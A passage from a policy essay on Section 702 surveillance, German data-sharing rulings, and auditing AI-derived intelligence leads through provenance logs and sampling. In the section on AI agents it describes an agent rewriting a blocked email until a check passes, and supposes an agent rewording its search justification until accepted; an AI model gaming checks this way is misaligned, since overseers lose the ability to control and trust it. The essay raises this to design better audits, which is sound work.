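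- **To prevent harm**, the agency may pass on information only to protect something especially important, such as life or the security of the state, and only if a danger is already reasonably specific.
- **To prosecute**, it may do so only for particularly serious crimes, and only if specific facts support the suspicion.

The law failed on both counts because it required the agency to share information about a long list of politically motivated offences, some of them fairly minor, even when there was no specific danger. The court also objected that the agency didn't have to log each transfer or name the legal basis for it. It gave parliament until the end of 2023 to write new rules.

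The third ruling, of 16 February 2023, concerned what police do with data they already have. Hesse's police used a Palantir platform, hessenDATA, to search and link their files under a state law, and Hamburg had passed a similar one. The court held that automated analysis can intrude on people's rights separately from the original collection, because it produces new knowledge about them. How serious the intrusion is depends on how much data goes in, what kind it is and how open-ended the method is. Lawmakers can restrict the data and the methods, or require a specific danger before police use the software. The judges warned particularly about self-learning systems, whose results may be hard to trace and may discriminate. The court struck down Hamburg's law immediately and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to fix its own.

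Judge Hall treated a search of lawfully collected messages as a new search, and the German Constitutional Court similarly treated an analysis of lawfully held data as a new intrusion. The FISA Court would accept neither position as a general rule.

### One lead under both rules

The two approaches give different results for the leads about Dana. The middle column shows what would happen if Congress required a warrant for U.S. person queries, with the usual exception for emergencies. The right-hand column shows what would happen if the United States applied its own version of the German test whenever intelligence reached someone investigating a crime.

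| What happens | Warrant rule | Handover test |
|---|---|---|
| An agent types in Dana's address, finds the false value and phones customs | A judge must approve the search | Stops the call, because the offence is too minor |
| An analyst asks who is undervaluing Turkish goods, and the software returns Dana's email | Probably no warrant, because nobody typed a name | Stops the call |
| The same question turns up a message in which Dana agrees to ship rifle parts | Probably no warrant | Allows the call and requires a record of it |
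| The model mistranslates *parça*, and a report says that Dana is shipping weapons components | No warrant, unless someone then searches for Dana | Probably allows the call |
| An agency buys Dana's location history from a broker | No warrant | Does not apply if the police buy their own copy |

A warrant protects Dana from being singled out, even if the agent finds nothing and tells nobody. Under the handover test, an analyst could still read every email Dana sent to the supplier, as long as no investigator heard about it. But the test applies however the analyst found the email, so it suits software that picks people out without being given a name. It would also have covered Hasbajrami's emails, and probably allowed the agency to pass them on, since supporting terrorism is a very serious crime.

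Neither rule would reliably catch the mistranslation. A judge reviewing a warrant application would read the English translation. Under the German test, exaggerating the offence would even make the lead easier to share, because weapons trafficking is serious enough to qualify and a false customs value is not.

The German test applies when an intelligence agency hands information to a separate police force, but an FBI agent can use intelligence in a criminal case without telling anyone. An American version would have to apply when the agent starts using the information for a criminal case, and often only the agent would know that this had happened. The German rules also let the officials who want to share the information make the first decision, without a judge. An informal tip to a friend in the police would be as hard to detect in Germany as in the United States.

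The two systems also protect different people. The warrant requirement would protect Americans but not the Istanbul supplier. In Germany, the Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad, and it limited how the service could pass on what it learned from them.

### Would Germany's test rebuild the wall?

The obvious American objection is that the German test would recreate the wall that kept FBI intelligence investigators and prosecutors apart before September 2001. The comparison is only partly fair, because the test allows sharing about terrorism and espionage, where the wall did the most harm. But the test requires facts, and the Russian warning about Tamerlan Tsarnaev might well have failed it, because the warning said he had become radical and planned to travel but did not describe an attack. Germans have had this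 argument too. A neo-Nazi cell called the National Socialist Underground murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007 without being caught, and official inquiries partly blamed how little the intelligence agencies and the police had told each other.

The effect on ordinary crime is easier to predict. FISA lets the agencies pass on evidence of crimes they come across. The German test would stop them from reporting a theft or a small fraud, and some victims would lose out. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether Americans think the government should use foreign intelligence surveillance to solve such crimes. The 2024 ban on searching only for evidence of a crime suggests that Congress has doubts.

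### Could a judge approve a search that names nobody?

The Supreme Court ruled on a closely related question on 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a robbery, police used a geofence warrant to have a technology company identify the phones that had been in a certain area at a certain time. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* explains that an ordinary warrant starts with a suspect, while a geofence warrant is meant to find one. The Court held that getting the data was a search, but sent the case back without deciding whether the search was lawful (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). As with Hasbajrami, a trial judge had found a violation but admitted the evidence because the officer had acted in good faith.

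*Chatrie* undercuts the idea that a search has to begin with a name. It may not reach Section 702, because the police in that case got records from a company, while an analyst searches messages the government already holds. It also leaves open what a judge could approve. To get a warrant to ask the question about weapons parts disguised as household goods, the analyst would need probable cause about people nobody had identified. The federal appeals court in New Orleans has held that geofence warrants are general warrants, which no judge can approve.

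The German ruling of 2013 suggests a way around this. The software could run the analyst's query and show the foreigners' messages, but report only that it had also found messages involving twelve Americans, with a file number for each. The analyst would have to request each American's messages separately, and in an American version a judge could decide. The analyst would have a better basis for a request than before the search, since the supplier's other messages might explain why one of the twelve mattered.

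The software would have to recognise Americans reliably, and even FBI staff have often failed to label Americans' names and addresses correctly. The number of requests could also overwhelm the judges, who would face up to 12,000 a year if analysts asked 1,000 such questions.

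## What would an audit of AI-derived leads have to record?

Nobody can enforce a warrant rule or a German-style handover test without knowing what the software searched, what it found and who received the results. A provenance record is a log of which data, tool, user and authority produced a lead, and where the lead went. No public document describes an American agency keeping one all the way from an intelligence database to an arrest.

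### What past failures require

The audits missed uses of the FBI's filtering tool because the software logged only what it recognised as a search. The database should instead record every message it releases, who received it and through which program, regardless of whether the user typed a name, clicked on one or asked a chatbot. But some programs fetch a large set of results once and then sort it on the user's screen. The database would record only that first retrieval, so the log also has to cover what the program displayed.

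A log should count people as well as commands. PCLOB's April 2026 staff report gives the example of an analyst who runs 50 numbers from a terrorist's phone as one job. If two of the numbers fail the legal test, all 50 queries count as violations. The log would then show one command and 50 violations, but the intrusion is measured by the number of people wrongly searched, which is at most two. For a question put to a language model, the log should record how many messages were shown and how many Americans were in them. The earlier question about weapons parts disguised as household goods would be logged as one question, 40 messages and 12 Americans.

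Because of parallel construction, an audit needs a source record that a prosecutor must see before filing charges. This would enforce the Justice Department Inspector General's condition that agents must not keep prosecutors from working out what to disclose. If the prosecutor has no security clearance, a cleared colleague could read the record. The record also has to contain the real reason for a search. According to the Inspector General's office, DEA staff often used informal exchanges to settle whether a request for phone records was justified, and the finished product might contain only a shorter written version of the reason.

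Auditing leads that pass through fusion centers would require a record that follows each lead from one agency to the next. The agency that produced a lead would number it before sending it out, and anyone who passed the lead on would include the number, even by phone. The sender and the recipient would both log the exchange. If a fusion center had logged a tip from the FBI but the FBI had no matching entry, an auditor would know to look into that exchange.

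When PCLOB asked how a 2021 change had affected the FBI's searches about foreigners, the bureau couldn't say, because it had shut down a critical system, lost staff and could not reconstruct the data. Records therefore have to remain usable after the system that made them is shut down. The DEA never reviewed the audit trail it kept for its bulk phone records because, an official explained, nobody had alleged a problem. People rarely allege problems with searches they don't know about, so audits need a fixed schedule.

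### One lead, field by field

Suppose the invented lead that ended with Dana's arrest over the painkillers began when an NSA analyst asked the question about household goods and the software translated *parça* as "component". All the details in the table are invented too.

| Field | Entry for this lead | What nobody could check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lead number | 0417 | Whether the tip the deputy received is the one that left the NSA |
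| Data source and legal authority | Emails from the supplier's account, under Section 702 | Which limits on sharing apply, and whether Dana might be owed notice |
| Model and version | Translation model 3.1; search model 2.4, set to fetch 200 messages and show 40 | Whether a known fault in that version affected the lead |
| Prompt | The analyst's question, the reason for it, and every search the software wrote for itself | Whether the search had a proper purpose |
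| Results shown and discarded | 40 shown, involving 12 Americans; 160 discarded; Dana's message ranked 31st | How many other people the search exposed |
| Confidence | Match score 0.58, against 0.84 for the top message; *parça* could also mean "piece of furniture" | Whether the report overstated the evidence |
| Reviewer | An analyst who read only the English | Whether anyone checked the Turkish |
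| Recipient | FBI agent, 2 March, given Dana's name on request; fusion center analyst, 4 March, by phone; deputy, 4 March, by text | Who passed the lead on, and whether the rules allowed it |
| Later use | Van stopped 5 March; no weapons parts; arrest for painkillers; prosecutor informed 9 March | Whether the lead was right, and whether it produced evidence |

The software can fill in most of these fields automatically, and it should, because people sometimes falsify them. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes an FBI employee who labelled a search about an American as one about a foreigner in order to see the results without writing a justification.

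The confidence field is easy to misread, because a message with a high match score may not be incriminating and a model can be confident about a wrong translation. The runner-up translation and the original Turkish are therefore more useful than the score. Printing "piece of furniture" beside "component" would probably have ended this lead, since Dana imports furniture.

Later use would be the hardest field to fill in, because the deputy would have to report back, and fusion centers have been poor at telling the people who supplied information what came of it. But without that entry, the NSA would never learn that the van held no weapons parts, and the mistranslation could stay in its files and support another lead.

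### What research on AI agents adds

Engineers face a similar problem with AI agents, which search databases, run other software and pass tasks to each other. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions an auditor must be able to answer: what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The paper shows that if the log lacks one field that a rule depends on, the auditor can't decide whether the system broke that rule, however many events the log contains. Justice Department lawyers had this problem with the FBI's filter searches.

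The question about context matters more for software than for people. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the email, and a person approves the second version. A log of only the sent email would not show that the first version was blocked. An agent searching Section 702 data could similarly reword its justification until the system accepted it, so the record has to include the refused attempts.

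The paper also grades how well a log resists tampering. The weakest kind is an ordinary database that staff can edit. A stronger kind gives each entry a code computed from its own contents and the previous entry's code, so if anyone changes an old entry, the codes no longer match. The strongest adds a digital signature, which lets an outsider check the log without trusting the agency's system. None of these methods can catch an entry that was false from the start or a tool that never wrote to the log.

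Recording each action is unlikely to slow an AI system much. In one test, software that intercepts each action, checks it against rules and writes a signed entry typically added 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model takes one to 30 seconds to respond. The test did not involve classified databases, and the software recorded which program acted but not the whole chain of people and agents behind it.

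Reconstructing that chain afterwards is unreliable. One method hides statistical marks in the text that each AI agent writes. When researchers removed the labels showing which agent had written what, the method named the right agent only about 22 to 24 percent of the time. Paraphrasing the text over the phone would probably destroy the marks.

Agencies could use an existing format. *Operational Identity* (2026) describes PROV-AGENT, which extends a web standard for describing where data came from to cover an agent's prompts, responses and decisions. Deciding who is responsible for the whole record would be harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that, when several organisations' agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep the audit trail coherent. Nobody has that role between the NSA and a county sheriff,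 so Congress would have to create it.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) offers general advice on governance, data, performance and monitoring, with questions for government agencies and their auditors. It is better suited to auditing AI tools than to auditing individual leads. An agency could do well in all four areas and still be unable to explain how one mistranslated email reached a deputy.

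*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) notes that vehicle makers must be able to trace their software from end to end. It predicts that other industries will get such a rule only after an incident forces it; intelligence sharing has already had several incidents.

### Tracing from both ends

In a forward audit, auditors pick retrievals from the log, find the ones that became leads, and follow each lead to a stop, search or arrest. This can reveal improper searches and reports that lost their caveats on the way to the police.

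Auditors can sample only the searches in the logs they have. In March 2026 the government reported a compliance rate of 98.9 percent in *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). The figure covers only searches that the FBI had identified as U.S. person queries and that Justice Department lawyers had reviewed. The FBI's auditors did not get the logs of a second search system until March 2025. Before then, a larger sample would not have helped them, because it could not have included searches missing from their logs.

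A backward audit starts from something the intelligence agency doesn't control, such as a list of court cases. Auditors would draw prosecutions at random and ask the officer in each one what prompted the stop or search. If it was a tip, they would ask whoever gave it what prompted the tip, and go on until they reached the person or program that first picked out the defendant. In Dana's case they would go from the deputy's texts to the fusion center, then to the FBI agent and the NSA report.

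Finally, the auditors would look for the matching record. If there is none, somebody kept the lead out of the log or used a tool that doesn't write to it. Suppose an FBI agent told them he had found Dana by clicking on a list of the supplier's contacts. If they found no such search in the log, they would know that the bureau had an unlogged tool.

Officers can lie or forget, so the auditors would need phone and message records as well as interviews. Court cases leave out people whom police stopped on a bad tip and let go, so the auditors would also have to sample traffic stops and cargo inspections that found nothing. Because no existing overseer can question both an NSA analyst and a county deputy, the work would need a joint federal and state team.

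As an easier check, auditors could also run a prepared search in every program that can reach the data and see whether each search appears in the log. Justice Department lawyers found the FBI's filter in roughly this way, by watching staff at work, but they have no access of their own to the FBI's systems.

### How many records to check

If auditors draw 300 records at random and find no violations, they can be 95 percent confident that the violation rate among all the records is below about 1 percent. If the rate were 1 percent, the chance of drawing 300 clean records would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. When a sample has no violations, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of records checked.

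| Records checked, with no violations found | The rate is probably below | Violations still possible among a million retrievals |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 percent | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent | 100 |

By the same arithmetic, if one record in 1,000 breaks the rules, auditors have to check about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation. This assumes that they recognise every violation they see. If they notice only half, finding none in 300 records puts the rate below 2 percent, rather than 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

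Real audits have used samples of about this size. Justice Department lawyers checked a random sample of 498 searches from May and June 2024 that FBI staff had labelled as not involving Americans. They found four violations, or 0.8 percent. If this is treated as a simple random sample, the result is consistent with a true rate of about 0.2 to 2 percent.

Violations also cluster, so a sample is less informative than its size suggests. In a larger review of such searches, one user accounted for 43 of the 149 violations. PCLOB reports that 5.29 percent of the FBI's searches broke the rules between December 2023 and May 2024, but that the figure would have been 1.61 percent without one analyst's mistakes. Software errors are likely to cluster more than human ones, because a faulty version can repeat its mistake in every record it touches. A sample of 300 records split equally among 20 tools would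 include only 15 from each. If all 15 were clean, auditors could conclude only that the tool's error rate was below about 18 percent, so they should draw a separate sample for each tool and each major version.

Auditors should also look harder at retrievals whose results left the agency. If a million retrievals produced 2,000 leads for the police, a random sample of 3,000 retrievals would include about six of those leads. Checking all 2,000 would be a better use of the auditors' time.

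Suppose that 1 percent of prosecutions began with an unlogged intelligence lead. A backward audit that traced 300 cases would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the auditors found the true source only a third of the time, they would need to trace about 900 cases for the same chance of finding one, and each case could take days.

### What the pending bills would require

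Only one of the bills described here is specifically about AI. The Lobby News' *S. 4402* (2026) lists a Senate bill, introduced in April, that would require a report on the use of AI with access to unminimized FISA information. The report would at least show whether language models read raw messages, but it would not create a log.

The other proposals would add audits of searches. The SAFE Act, which Senator Mike Lee introduced in February, would have the Justice Department audit FBI searches every 180 days and its Inspector General audit FISA compliance every three years, according to Congress.wiki (2026). The Government Surveillance Reform Act would renew Section 702 until April 2030 with more warrants, audits and public reporting (ModernAction, *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, 2026). The renewal that the Senate rejected in the spring included a monthly civil liberties review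 of FBI searches (House Rules Committee, *Rules Committee Print 119–27*, 2026). It would also have required an audit of how agencies choose their targets, according to the Washington Times (2026).

The published summaries of these bills mention audits of searches, targets and compliance with FISA, but no audit that would follow a lead to a police department. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

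### Secrecy, cost and reluctant agents

A leak of a full provenance record would be very damaging, because the record would contain the supplier's email address, the words that attracted the NSA's attention and the languages the NSA's software translates badly. Hackers have already broken into the network that Homeland Security uses to share intelligence with fusion centers, so keeping these records in one big database would be a mistake.

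Each agency could instead keep its own part of the record and share only what the next person needs. The deputy would get the lead number, a warning that nobody had checked the translation, and the limits on using the tip. A cleared prosecutor could use the number to ask for the rest. Some would still object, because a defence lawyer who saw the number in a sheriff's file would learn that an intelligence lead existed. The government would probably want the number kept out of the file, and then the link to the rest of the record would be easy to lose again.

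Staff time would cost far more than storage and processing. At three reviews each, the FBI's 7,413 searches for Americans in 2025 needed about 22,000 reviews. The bureau's national security audit unit had three employees and three contractors during the Inspector General's review, and the contract was due to end in 2026. Ariga (2023), then chief data scientist at the GAO, told senators that independent audits of AI were important but that agencies would struggle to manage AI responsibly without people who had the right skills.

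Some of the money could come from cutting work that the Inspector General thinks is duplicated. His report suggested that the FBI's auditors might check only a sample of searches, since Justice Department lawyers already reviewed them all. Checking 3,000 searches in 2025 instead of 7,413 would have saved the auditors about 4,400 reviews, though tracing one lead through several agencies takes far longer than reading one log entry. The FBI also plans to replace its main search system, which staff described as "antiquated" and "brittle", and building logging into the new system would be cheaper than adding it to the old one.

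Audits may already discourage some FBI staff from searching, and some agents might not call a fusion center if they had to log every call. That is a serious worry when the call is a warning about an attack, so an emergency rule could let agents share first and fill in the record within a day. Some reluctance would be welcome when the lead is only a hunch, like the one about Dana's van.

Some evidence suggests that paperwork does not permanently deter searches. The FBI's searches in sensitive categories, such as politicians and journalists, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, even though they need extra approval. The number of searches it ran in batch jobs rose from 673 to 3,486 over the same period. The bureau had not formally studied either increase, but it thought that staff had become more familiar with the rules and had more operational need. Some of the batch searches were for material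 that prosecutors owed to defendants.

### When the log becomes a surveillance file

A log of every American whose messages the software retrieved would also identify Americans who write to people the government is watching. If the NSA deleted Dana's emails after five years but kept the log, an official could still learn that Dana had corresponded with a suspected arms broker.

The log should use message numbers instead of names where possible, with the key stored separately. Investigators should have no access to the log, and each time an auditor opens an entry, the log should record it. Even with these protections, the software has to work out who is American to count how many Americans a search affected, which means examining people more closely than the search itself required.

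Deciding when to delete the records is harder. Deleting them soon protects privacy, but defendants may need them for many years. The FBI searched for Agron Hasbajrami in 2011, and a judge did not rule on those searches until 2025. One compromise would be to keep the full record for any lead that left the agency. For other retrievals, the agency could delete the details after the audit and keep only the totals. But if somebody passed on a lead without logging it, the agency would wrongly count that retrieval among the others and delete the evidence.

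### Could AI do the auditing?

In 2023 PCLOB recommended that the FBI explore using machine learning in its audits. Congress then ordered a study of how software could monitor the bureau's searches in near real time. The Director of National Intelligence sent the results to the congressional committees in July 2025.

The FBI has developed a training tool called Query Assistant, which it planned to launch that August. Staff enter a proposed search and their reason for it, and the tool rates the risk of a violation as low, medium or high, partly by comparing the search with past violations. Its developers were also exploring whether machine learning could help staff write their justifications. That would make the justifications less useful to an auditor, because a model that learned from past violations what auditors object to would make them look better even if the searches were no better.

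AI would be good at the clerical part of an audit. It could read every record, compare each search with its approval, match a sender's entry with the recipient's, and flag a justification that someone had pasted into 60 searches. It would be much less reliable at checking whether the facts in a justification were true, since that usually means asking people or looking at another file.

An AI auditor can also raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose one record in 1,000 breaks the rules, and the auditor reads a million records, catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other records. It would flag 900 violations and 19,980 compliant records, so people would have to check about 23 flagged records for each violation they found.

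The software would also miss 100 violations, and the auditors would find that number hard to measure. If they checked a random 3,000 of the records that the software had passed, they would most likely find no violations. But even then, the software could have missed almost 1,000, which is more than it caught.

Planting violations in the log would be a better test. If the software caught all of 300 invented violations, auditors could be fairly confident that it missed fewer than 1 percent of violations of that kind. Real violations might be harder to spot, and some may not be in the log at all, so people would still have to trace cases back from court.
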